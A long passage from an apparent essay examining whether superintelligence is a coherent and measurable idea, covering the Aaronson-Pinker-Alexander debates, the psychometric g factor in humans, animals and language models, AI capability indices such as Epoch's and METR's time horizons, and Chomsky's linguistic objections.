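Aaronson admitted in his reply that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, let alone superintelligence. Instead, he gave the example of a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Starting from the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, in a few hours, and general relativity, which he completed in 1915, a few days later. If thinking is a kind of computation, the program could in principle work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson then added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan and Jane Austen, with thousands of copies of each. He argued that such a group would quickly dominate the world's intellectual life. That seems enough to call its members superintelligent, though whether anyone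 can build them remains an engineering question.

Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself, and a faster Einstein would have reached the same impractical conclusion sooner. Pinker also argued that speed helps little in a search through all possible theories, because their number grows exponentially with their complexity. There are 2^100 theories that take 100 bits to write down. A searcher a thousand times faster can cover theories of about 110 bits in the same time, because 2^10 is roughly a thousand.

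That is a good argument against blind search, but Aaronson objected that it replaced his example with a different one. In his example, the program already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories before he sped it up. Pinker's other point, that even a fast physicist has to wait for experiments, limits how quickly such a mind could make discoveries but doesn't show that it couldn't surpass us. Einstein's politics only show that one sped-up genius would not be good at everything. Aaronson's larger group partly makes up for this, since its members can cover each other's weak subjects.

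Aaronson and Pinker returned to the subject in July. The writer Sarah Constantin had noticed that Pinker defends the g factor, a statistical summary of the tendency for people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. She asked why g should lose its meaning just above the human range. According to Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker replied that g is useful for comparing people but "completely irrelevant" to AI. He likened it to the overall score in a pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good fencers, but that doesn't explain how a body works or how to build a super-athlete. Hanania later suggested to Pinker that debates about g might have led people to picture species and machines on a single scale.

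Pinker then compared superintelligence with the powers of Superman. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and would recognize it on sight. But no single physiology produces all of these, and a higher dose of steroids will not give them to an athlete. Engineers used separate methods to build machines that fly and machines that see through flesh.

Aaronson noticed that this was a different claim from the one he had been answering. He had understood Pinker to deny that the concept was coherent, but a concept is coherent if people could recognize an example of it in practice, even if none will ever exist. If the dispute was about what can physically exist, he saw little reason to think that human brains were near the limit. The width of the birth canal and a tight energy budget had restricted their size, and evolution had not shaped them for algebraic number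 theory. He also had a good counterexample to the Superman comparison. A 19th-century sceptic could have asked why any one device should play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do hard calculations. The general-purpose computer does all of these very different jobs with one mechanism.

Pinker replied that people had also predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which nobody built because they would be difficult to make and hardly worth having. He added that driving alone had taken an enormous engineering effort aimed specifically at driving, and that Aaronson should multiply that effort by every other task. Evidence could settle this part of the disagreement. Pinker expects each ability to need its own engineering, but if one method improves many abilities at once, the computer is a better comparison for AI than Superman is.

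### The duel that became a correspondence

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had taken part in the 2022 emails. On 20 September 2026, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, he challenged Pinker on X to a public debate "anywhere, anytime", saying that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, because he considers formal debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He apologized for any unintended offence but still called most of the doom scenarios preposterous.

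The first of the letter's four arguments repeats Pinker's objection from 2022. In the wording that Alexander reproduces, Pinker complains that forecasters treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" and extrapolate it from animals through dull and smart humans to AI, and finally to "perfect omniscience". According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, he also argues that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, and that careful safety engineering with independent oversight would do more good than talk of doom. These two points are about how dangerous a superintelligent machine would be, and only the objection about quantity bears on whether one could exist.

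Alexander replied with an open letter of his own. He answers the first argument by saying that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He says he needs nothing "more complicated or philosophically dubious than this".

Alexander needs a little more than a rising trend, because a series can keep rising without ever reaching a given level. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason why it should do so just short of human ability. That makes human ability an unlikely ceiling, though it doesn't establish how far below or above it the real ceiling lies. His better argument is that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and political forecasts, often without specific training in the extra skills. If that is right,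 it is evidence against Pinker's picture of one gadget per problem.

In November, Pinker (2026) responded to Alexander's letter at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Four days later, Robbins (2026) judged the exchange in the novelist's voice in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. She gave Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism, and answered Alexander's talk of machines smarter than humans by asking, "Smarter at what?"

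### The impossibility of large machines

Alexander thinks that question is flawed, and he cites a parody to show why. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, gives seven mock-serious arguments that machines larger than people are impossible. One is that "larger" has no clear meaning. A tall, thin person is bigger than a short, fat one in one respect and smaller in another, and the comparison gets harder with other shapes, such as a snake that is many feet long and a few inches high. By this reasoning, nobody should say that a machine is bigger than a human, yet a cruise ship plainly is. Alexander concludes that a word can be vague in close cases and still be clear in extreme ones.

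The joke refutes the argument that machines cannot surpass us because intelligence has many dimensions. Length, height, width and weight are separate dimensions too, and the ship exceeds a person in all of them.

But intelligence differs from size in two important ways. Size has a few dimensions that everybody agrees on, whereas a list of intellectual abilities has no obvious end. Geometry also links the measures of size, so they increase together. Doubling a hull's length, width and height makes its surface area four times as large and its volume eight times as large. No theorem implies that a program that gets better at proofs must also get better at judging character. The parody shows that the idea of surpassing people in every respect makes sense, but a forecaster who expects it to happen also needs a reason why abilities should grow together.

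### Better at everything

A small example shows how much a forecaster can say without a single scale. Suppose that a human and two machines have these invented scores:

| | Proving theorems | Writing software | Judging character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Machine A | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| Machine B | 70 | 60 | 55 |

Machine A beats the human at two abilities out of three. With equal weights, its average is 63, so it looks more intelligent than the human. But if judging character counts for 60% and the other two abilities for 20% each, A scores (0.2 × 90) + (0.2 × 80) + (0.6 × 20) = 46 and falls behind. Whether A is "more intelligent" depends on the weights, as Pinker would expect.

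Machine B beats the human on all three tests, so its average is higher under any weights. Mathematicians say that B dominates the human. This comparison does not require the tests to share a unit. Someone could replace the theorem scores with the number of problems solved in an hour, and B would still be ahead. But dominance does not rank A against B, because each beats the other on at least one test.

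Alexander uses this idea to address the uneven abilities of current systems. He says AI is better than people at some things and worse at others, but if it keeps improving, it will eventually be better even at the things it is relatively bad at. For Machine A, that means its score for judging character has to rise from 20 to above 50. Better theorem-proving would raise A's average without bringing it closer to dominance, so Alexander's conclusion requires the weakest abilities to keep improving, which a rising average doesn't guarantee.

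Dominance is also a severe test when the list of abilities is long. If a machine had a 99% chance of surpassing people at each of 100 abilities, and the chances were independent, its chance of surpassing them at all 100 would be only 0.99^100, or about 37%. Pinker asked Aaronson whether "everything" was supposed to include achieving notoriety and vindicating pet ideas. Aaronson's phrase was "everything important", which is more reasonable but leaves room for dispute about what is important. Few would bother to argue about that if a machine surpassed people at science, engineering, business and persuasion and fell short only at recognizing a grandmother.

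### What an explosion needs

Good's definition already avoids a single scale of intelligence, since it compares his ultraintelligent machine with people at each of "all the intellectual activities". To say that the machine "far" surpasses people, we need a way to measure the gap at each activity, such as how long a person would take to do the same work, but we don't need a way to compare one activity with another. Good's first step involves only the activity of designing machines, so a machine that does this better than any engineer can start the process even if it is very bad at poetry.

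In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument for a singularity in terms of intelligence, then asked whether it would survive if no such quantity existed. He thought it would, provided that some capacity G amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. Suppose that people have 100 units of G and build a machine with 110. If each machine can build a successor with 10% more G than its own, the the second machine has 121 units, the third has about 133, and the tenth has about 259. G could be skill at designing AI systems, which fits Pinker's definition of intelligence because it specifies a goal and an environment.

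But designing AI also takes several skills, including writing code, choosing which experiments to run and noticing when a good result is misleading. A successor that is stronger at the first and weaker at the last is like Machine A, and might or might not be the better designer. A laboratory can find out by having it design another machine, but then has to decide what would make that machine better. If the laboratory goes by test scores, it may get machines that keep getting better at the tests but no better at building their successors. The process runs away only if the machines get better at making the next improvement, so Pinker's demand that people name the goal is useful here.

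A runaway rise in G would not by itself produce superintelligence. Chalmers also had to assume that G at least loosely tracks the other capacities people care about, and he listed a failure of this correlation among the possible obstacles to a singularity. Pinker's objection is strongest against this assumption. Machines might become extraordinary at designing machines but remain mediocre at diplomacy or medicine, so an explosion in that one skill would not produce a machine that surpassed people across the board. Forecasters do not need a single quantity called intelligence, but they still have to show that AI systems that improve at one kind of work tend to improve at the rest.

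## Can general intelligence be measured?

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Researchers have since found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests, including tests that seem to have little in common, such as vocabulary and mental rotation. Spearman thought a single hidden quantity explained the pattern, and he called it *g*, for general intelligence. Forecasters and sceptics now disagree about whether machines have anything similar.

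### Where g comes from

Two tests have a correlation of 1 if a person's score on one fixes their score on the other, and 0 if it gives no hint of it. Suppose psychologists give three tests to a large group and find that every pair correlates at 0.5. They rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 3. They then look for the weighted combination of scores that varies most from person to person, which statisticians call the first principal component. Here the three tests deserve equal weights. The plain sum of the scores has a variance of

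3 + (6 × 0.5) = 6,

because each test contributes its own variance and each of the three pairs contributes its correlation twice. By convention the squares of the weights must add up to 1, which divides this figure by 3 and leaves 2. The first component therefore carries 2 of the 3 units of variance, or two thirds.

The 67% is high partly because there are only three tests. Even if they were unrelated, the first component would account for a third of the variance. For *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, its share is [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k*, so ten tests with the same correlations of 0.5 would give only 55%. Factor analysis in the strict sense treats each score as a mixture of a shared factor and something specific to the test. On that model, correlations of 0.5 mean that the factor accounts for half the variance of each test, so the same data can yield 67% or 50%, depending on the method.

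In people, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Independently designed sets of tests give versions of g that correlate above 0.95, and g predicts school results and job performance. Krakauer calls this regularity psychometric g, and distinguishes it from psychological g, a single mental capacity that causes the regularity. The evidence for psychometric g is very good, but whether psychological g exists is much less settled.

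Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations can arise without any general ability. If a mind contains 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, or "bonds", and each test draws on a random 500 of them, then any two tests share about 250 bonds. That is half of what each test uses, so their scores correlate at 0.5. Three such tests reproduce the example above, in which the first component accounts for two thirds of the variance.

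Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, that abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading then enlarges the vocabulary. If two abilities each end up at their own independent limit plus 0.3 times the level of the other, they will correlate at about 0.55 across people.

Both explanations count against the idea that general intelligence is a single mechanism in the brain that an engineer could copy and strengthen. They weaken the forecasters' argument less, because both accept that abilities are correlated. A machine with more bonds, or one whose skills reinforced each other, would still tend to be better at most things.

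*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out a more serious limitation. The g factor describes the population that took the tests, and doesn't measure how general any one member is. If everyone's scores doubled, the correlations between tests would stay the same. Abilities that nearly everyone has also contribute almost nothing to g, because they hardly vary. Most adults can cross a crowded room or recognize a friend, but engineers have found both abilities very hard to build into machines. A machine could therefore do extremely well on the tests that best reveal g in people and still lack abilities that no psychologist thought to test.

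### Mice, monkeys and ravens

In his reply to Pinker, Alexander argues that g is not unique to humans. He says that researchers have found something like it in rats, primates and birds, and that it may be a simple function of how many neurons an animal has. The studies he refers to vary a good deal in what they measured.

Some studies compare individuals within one species, as Spearman did. Britt Anderson reported a general factor in rats in 1993, though he ended his paper's title with a cautious "Intelligence?". Researchers have studied mice more extensively. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* describes an experiment that tested 56 mice on five learning tasks, including fear conditioning, telling odours apart and finding their way around. Performance correlated positively across all the tasks, and one factor explained 38% of the differences. If that figure is a first component's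 share, the formula above implies an average correlation of only about 0.2.

Results from other species are mixed. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, found a general factor in cotton-top tamarins that accounted for a small but significant part of the variance in each task. Results for most bird species look similar to those for mice, but *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* notes that the results for song sparrows required two factors. *A Modular Mind?* describes a chimpanzee study in which one factor was also not enough, and *Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species* reports no general factor in two species of mouse lemur.

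Small samples explain some of the disagreement, and statistical methods may also contribute. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) warn that compressing many scores into a few components incorrectly can produce spurious results. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) consider the rodent and primate studies consistent with general intelligence, but they want independent tests before anyone equates a statistical factor with it.

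The two papers Alexander names for primates and birds compare whole species instead. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, gathered reports on 62 primate species and found that species that often invent new behaviours also tend to use tools, learn from each other, dig out hidden food and deceive their companions. This is fairly good support for the common-sense view that some primate species are generally cleverer than others.

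The other paper, by Evan MacLean and colleagues in 2014, is weaker support than Alexander suggests. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes the two tasks given to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, an animal that had learned to find food in one place had to search elsewhere after watching someone move it. In the other, it had to reach around the side of a transparent cylinder instead of grabbing straight at the food inside. Species with larger brains did better, but both tasks test self-control, so the results cannot show that many different abilities are correlated.

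The link with brain size is also less general than it first appeared. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reports that only monkeys and apes beat chance on the first task, and that brain size predicted performance only among them. MacLean's sample also included very few birds. Other researchers tested more, and *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that the birds performed as well as apes with far larger brains. Alexander could answer that bird brains pack neurons very densely, so these results are stronger evidence against brain volume than against his suggestion about neuron number.

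A correlation across species may also have a different cause from one within a species. Elephants are stronger than mice and live longer, but a strong elephant won't necessarily outlive a weak one. Language models of different sizes and generations are more like different species than like members of one, so Reader and colleagues' result is the closest parallel to what Alexander claims about AI. It suggests that many abilities can improve together as brains change, but it doesn't establish whether a single quantity underlies them all.

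### One factor in language models

For machines, Alexander relies on *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 language models on eight benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and understanding of several languages. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in the scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpreted the first as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming.

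Alexander describes this as one factor that explains about 80% of the variance in an AI's scores "on any benchmark". The figure is the share of total variance across these eight benchmarks, and the share for a particular benchmark may be much lower. Ruan and colleagues caution that such an analysis depends heavily on which models and benchmarks it includes.

The choice of models matters because they differed so much in size. In a group aged from 4 to 20, scores on tests of arithmetic, spelling and throwing would correlate strongly, because older children are better at all three. The correlations would be much lower among 12-year-olds alone. Training computation seems to affect language models' scores much as age affects children's. Within each family of models, each tenfold increase in training computation raised the first component by about the same amount.

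That makes the factor less like human g, but it may be more useful to forecasters. Nobody knows how to raise a person's g at will, whereas a company can buy more computation and expect most scores to rise. Ruan and colleagues also used simple benchmarks and models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. The factor therefore gave some information about tasks outside the tests used to derive it.

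Other teams have also found one large factor, though its size varies. Krakauer cites a study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac of 591 models, in which the factor explained about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores show achievement rather than intelligence, because the factor looked more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In November 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a general component and a second one he nicknamed "Claudiness". He chose the name because Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at working as agents and unusually bad at vision and mathematics for their overall level.

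Krakauer's main analysis covers only 19 models and five benchmarks, and its first component accounts for 90% of the variance. Because newer models tend to be better at everything, he tried to remove the effect of time by estimating each model's expected score from its release date and analysing how far its actual score departed from that. The average correlation between benchmarks was then 0.71. If all the correlations were equal, the first component would account for [1 + (4 × 0.71)]/5, or 77%, of the variance, which is the share he reports. This is the best evidence here that the common factor doesn't only reflect release dates.

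Krakauer also argues that the factor has begun to weaken. It accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from the following six months. He attributes the decline to companies specializing in different techniques. But each period contains only seven models, and some of the tests had become so easy that the best models all scored near the top, which also weakens correlations. A second factor seems to appear with the reasoning models that arrived in late 2024, but he could not confirm it with a statistical check.

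His claim that skills trade off against each other is harder to accept. After he subtracted the general factor, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which he took as evidence of a trade-off. But the five tests count almost equally, so subtracting the general factor is much like subtracting each model's average score. What remains must then add up to roughly zero for every model, so the average correlation will be about −1/4 even if nothing trades off. It is more informative that hard mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate positively after the subtraction, as do school arithmetic and programming.

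### Scores for machines

A common factor shows that models differ in a similar way on many tests, but it doesn't measure how intelligent any of them is. Researchers have proposed several scores for this purpose, each based on a different choice of what to count.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence without reference to humans, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Its formula adds up an agent's performance across environments, halving an environment's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. In one sample environment, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. Nobody tells the agent whether the coins are fair, so a good agent has to learn that from the results. A narrow system like Deep Blue gets a very low score. If the rules of chess took a 1,000-bit program to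 write down, beating the world champion would add at most 2^(−1,000) to its total. A crude program that remembers which actions earned rewards would score higher.

That seems right for Deep Blue, but the same weighting makes nearly everything people care about count for very little. A hospital or a stock market is far more complicated than chess, so it would count for even less. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of the razor. Since nobody can compute the score exactly, Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by running simple agents in randomly generated environments. The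 score also doesn't account for how much time or computing power the agent needs.

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzles, thinks that a test of skill alone doesn't measure intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, but one needs 10 rounds of practice and the other 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on Chollet's puzzles differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

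The latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts the system in an unfamiliar game without instructions and compares the number of moves it takes with a person's. When the test came out in March, the best model scored 0.5%. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. A gap that large makes it hard to tell whether the score measures the model alone or the model combined with its software.

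Counting moves also leaves out thinking time and earlier training. A model could think for an hour before each move, or have trained on thousands of similar games, without raising its count. Chollet's definition requires adjusting for earlier experience, but outsiders rarely know what a company used for training. A machine's abilities also matter to forecasters, regardless of how efficiently it learned them. If a machine designed better AI systems than any engineer could, Good's argument would apply to it.

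*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the standard psychological theory of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a score of 100 means AGI. Marcus and Bengio are both co-authors, although sceptics and forecasters in this field seldom agree on terms.

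| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's scores on individual abilities are more informative than its total. It scored full marks in mathematics but none for storing what it learned from experience, the weakness Bostrom had in mind when he said that current systems cannot keep learning. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 but no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They also admit that other weights would be reasonable. If long-term storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total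 would drop from 57 to about 44.

The test's main drawback for anyone interested in a singularity is that its scale stops at 100. A model that can do calculus and one that can prove famous conjectures can both score 10 in mathematics. The test can show whether a machine has reached the level of an educated adult, but not how far it has surpassed that level.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score for each model, has no such ceiling. It works like a chess rating, except that it is based on benchmark results instead of games between players. A statistical procedure finds the capability of each model, and the difficulty and steepness of each benchmark, that best reproduce the known results. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness such that every 10 points of capability triple the odds of a correct answer. A model rated 140 would get half the questions right,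 one rated 150 would get 75%, and one rated 160 would get 90%. Because some models have been tested on both easier and harder benchmarks, Epoch can compare a system from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they never took the same test.

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at 125.8, OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. Alexander calls the index "a sort of IQ-type number for AI", which is fair, though it has no human average for comparison. The index is built on the assumption that one number per model is enough, so its existence is not evidence for a general factor. A model that is brilliant at programming and poor at vision could get the same rating as one that is fairly good at both.

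### Do the tests mean the same for machines?

A test score is useful because it indicates abilities that the test doesn't measure. A person who passes a law exam can usually also read a client's letter, remember last week's meeting and notice that a contract has a page missing. Examiners leave these abilities untested because, in people, they tend to come with the knowledge that the exam tests. A model may pass the exam without having them.

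Psychologists test working memory by asking people to repeat digits backwards. People find this difficult because they can hold only a few digits in mind, but a model that still has the digits in its input faces a different task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this problem with Hendrycks and colleagues' approach. It is still unknown whether adapted test items measure the same property in machines, and decades of testing people cannot answer that question. Researchers would have to check whether a machine's score predicts its performance on other work, as Ruan and colleagues did on a small scale.

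A model's training data may also have included the test questions or similar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on material close to the tests, and they recommend rewording questions to check whether the score holds up. In February 2026, OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of whether a model can fix real software bugs, and found that leading models' training data had included some of the problems, which makes the models look better than they are. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* also reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores.

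When a model proves something that no mathematician had proved, it cannot have memorized the answer, though its training data may have included many of the methods. Solving new problems like this is much better evidence of ability than gaining another point on an old benchmark, but experts need time to check the results, and nobody chose the problems to represent intellectual work in general.

Psychologists testing human intelligence have also mistaken familiarity for ability. During the First World War, American psychologists tested more than a million army recruits. One question was whether Crisco, a brand of cooking fat, was a medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food. Recent immigrants often did badly, and in 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham used the results to argue that people from northern Europe were innately more intelligent. He withdrew the argument in 1930. By then Congress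 had severely restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe, and supporters of such limits had cited the tests.

A February 2026 essay in The Conversation argues that comparisons between AI and people repeat the old faults of intelligence tests, which are culturally biased and reward practice. It also objects that human achievements come from groups who share a language and build on each other's work, so an individual's test score is the wrong standard for a machine. That is a reasonable objection to declaring that a model has surpassed humanity after comparing it with one exam candidate. But it doesn't rule out comparing AI with people, since researchers could compare a group of AI agents with a laboratory's staff.

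The link to that history is sometimes direct. Legg and Hutter quote a definition of intelligence that 52 experts signed, calling it fairly mainstream. The statement containing it, first published in *The Wall Street Journal* in 1994, also endorsed contested claims about average IQ differences between racial groups. This is a good reason to be careful about borrowing from the field, but it does not refute the definition, which refers to reasoning, planning and learning. Legg and Hutter's formula also makes no use of IQ.

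### Fifteen points of what?

A valid test would still not justify the statement that machine intelligence is growing exponentially. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, which is a straight line. But Epoch chose the size of a point itself, by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Someone else could define capability as

2^(score/10),

which doubles with every 10 points. The same 15 points a year then become 2^1.5, or a 2.8-fold rise every year. The models rank in the same order on both scales, and no test result would change.

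Percentage comparisons are also unreliable, because they depend on the scale. GPT-5's rating is 19% higher than GPT-4's on Epoch's index, 5.4 times as high on the doubling scale, and 2.1 times as high by Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score. None of these figures measures how much more intelligent GPT-5 is. Temperature in Celsius has the same problem, because 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. Physicists solved it by finding an absolute zero and a law that fixes the size of a degree, but nobody has done that for intelligence.

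The claim that progress has sped up also depends on the choice of scale. Epoch says that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, or roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. On a scale that counted each later point as about half a point, progress would have been steady. Epoch has a reason to prefer its own scale, because on any given benchmark, a gain of the same number of points always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. The acceleration therefore shows that the odds of success on benchmarks have grown faster, but it takes a further argument to show that intelligence has too.

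The choice of scale also affects the theoretical argument. Chalmers's version requires each machine to build a successor with a fixed percentage more of some capacity. Machines that gained 1.4 points per generation on Epoch's index would gain about 10% per generation on the doubling scale. The same gains in ability would therefore look linear on the index and exponential on the doubling scale.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) raises a related difficulty. He defines a singularity as an infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time, then asks what anyone would observe. A speed explosion is easy to define because computing speed has a clear unit. But if a society of simulated minds and everything around them sped up equally, its members would notice nothing, and slower people outside would soon be unable to follow events. Hutter wonders whether an intelligence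 explosion has happened if neither group experiences one. Outsiders could still count new drugs, proofs or machines per year, and forecasts of those counts would not need a unit of intelligence.

### Measuring in hours

METR's time horizon follows that approach and measures AI in units of human work. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A simple version of the curve is

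P(success) = 1/(1 + *t*/*h*),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the horizon. With a horizon of 60 minutes, a model would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, about 61 times GPT-4's horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Unlike the ratios in the previous section, this one has a definite meaning, because an hour is twice as long as half an hour. METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months. Over a year, the horizon would grow 17-fold at METR's rate and 8-fold if it doubled every four months.

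The newest models are largely beyond the range of this measure. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. METR has too few long tasks, and adding each one requires paying skilled people for days of work. A correction in March had already lowered the figures for some recent models by up to 20%. Exact horizons given for the best models of late 2026 are therefore mostly extrapolations.

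The measure is also incomplete, even though its unit is natural. Half the attempts fail at the 50% horizon, which is acceptable if someone can easily check the result but useless if a failure crashes an aircraft. On the simple curve above, a 60-minute horizon shrinks to 15 minutes if the user wants 80% success. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the outcome, and a lot of real work has neither. Nor is a task necessarily difficult because it takes people a long time. A spreadsheet can add a million numbers in about a second, which would take a person weeks, but nobody would call it highly intelligent.

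The spreadsheet shows that a time horizon depends on the kind of work as well as the machine, so for METR's figure the answer to "Smarter at what?" is mainly software. METR compared several kinds of work in July 2025. Horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen and clicking were dozens of times shorter than those for programming, but they were growing at a broadly similar rate. This favours Alexander, since abilities at very different levels were rising together. Self-driving was improving much more slowly, which favours Pinker, who had picked driving as his example of a skill that needs its own engineering.

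## Does skill with language show intelligence?

A time horizon measures what a model can get done, but Chomsky and several other linguists care more about how a system produces its answers. They argue that a program can use language fluently without being intelligent. If they are right, fluency is poor evidence that machines are approaching human intelligence, let alone surpassing it.

### A program as a theory

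In the 2013 interview with Danaylov, Chomsky said that "a program is a theory", written in a notation that a machine can execute. He would therefore ask the same question of a program as of any theory, "Does it give insight and understanding?" He thought existing programs gave none. By Danaylov's account, Chomsky considered Deep Blue and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson little more than publicity.

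Chomsky explained the point through chess in remarks that Truthdig reported. He said that if 100 grandmasters spend years working out what a program should do in every sort of position, the program will beat a grandmaster who has half an hour to think. He thought this was good for IBM but had "no intellectual interest". He would be interested in a machine that did anything like the creative things every four-year-old does, but he doubted that anyone knew how to begin building one.

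As an argument that smart machines are far off, this has three steps:

1. A smart program would be a theory of being smart.
2. We are "eons away" from such a theory.
3. We are therefore eons away from a smart program.

Step 1 is weak because it assumes that engineers must understand intelligence before they can produce it. Evolution produced clever animals without any theory. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no advice from grandmasters, and beat the strongest chess program of the time. To build a language model, engineers write a fairly short training procedure, which sets billions of numbers that nobody chose. Leon Bergen, a linguist at the University of California San Diego, told Johnson that researchers had built very capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful". Chomsky can fairly reply that such a system explains nothing about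 the human mind, but that objection concerns its value to science.

Chomsky made a stronger claim in a *New York Times* essay in March 2023, written with the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. Bove (2023), in *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are 'marvels of machine learning'*, quotes their view that the differences between models and people "place significant limitations on what these programs can do". The worst limitation, they wrote, is that models cannot explain. A program can use past temperatures to predict tomorrow's, but explaining the weather also requires knowing what would happen if the sun were dimmer. They called this grasp of "what could and could not be the case" a mark of true intelligence. Unlike the complaint about insight, this claim is about performance, so it can be tested.

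### Impossible languages

The essay also accused language models of being "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Linguists call a language impossible if no child could acquire it in the normal way. Chomsky's favourite evidence comes from sentences like "The man who is tall is happy". English speakers turn this into a question by moving the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A rule that moved the first "is" would be easier to state, but it would produce "Is the man who tall is happy?", a mistake that children hardly ever make.

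Chomsky concludes that children are born expecting rules about phrases rather than rules that count words. If a language model learns counting rules just as easily, it lacks this bias and cannot explain why human languages are the way they are.

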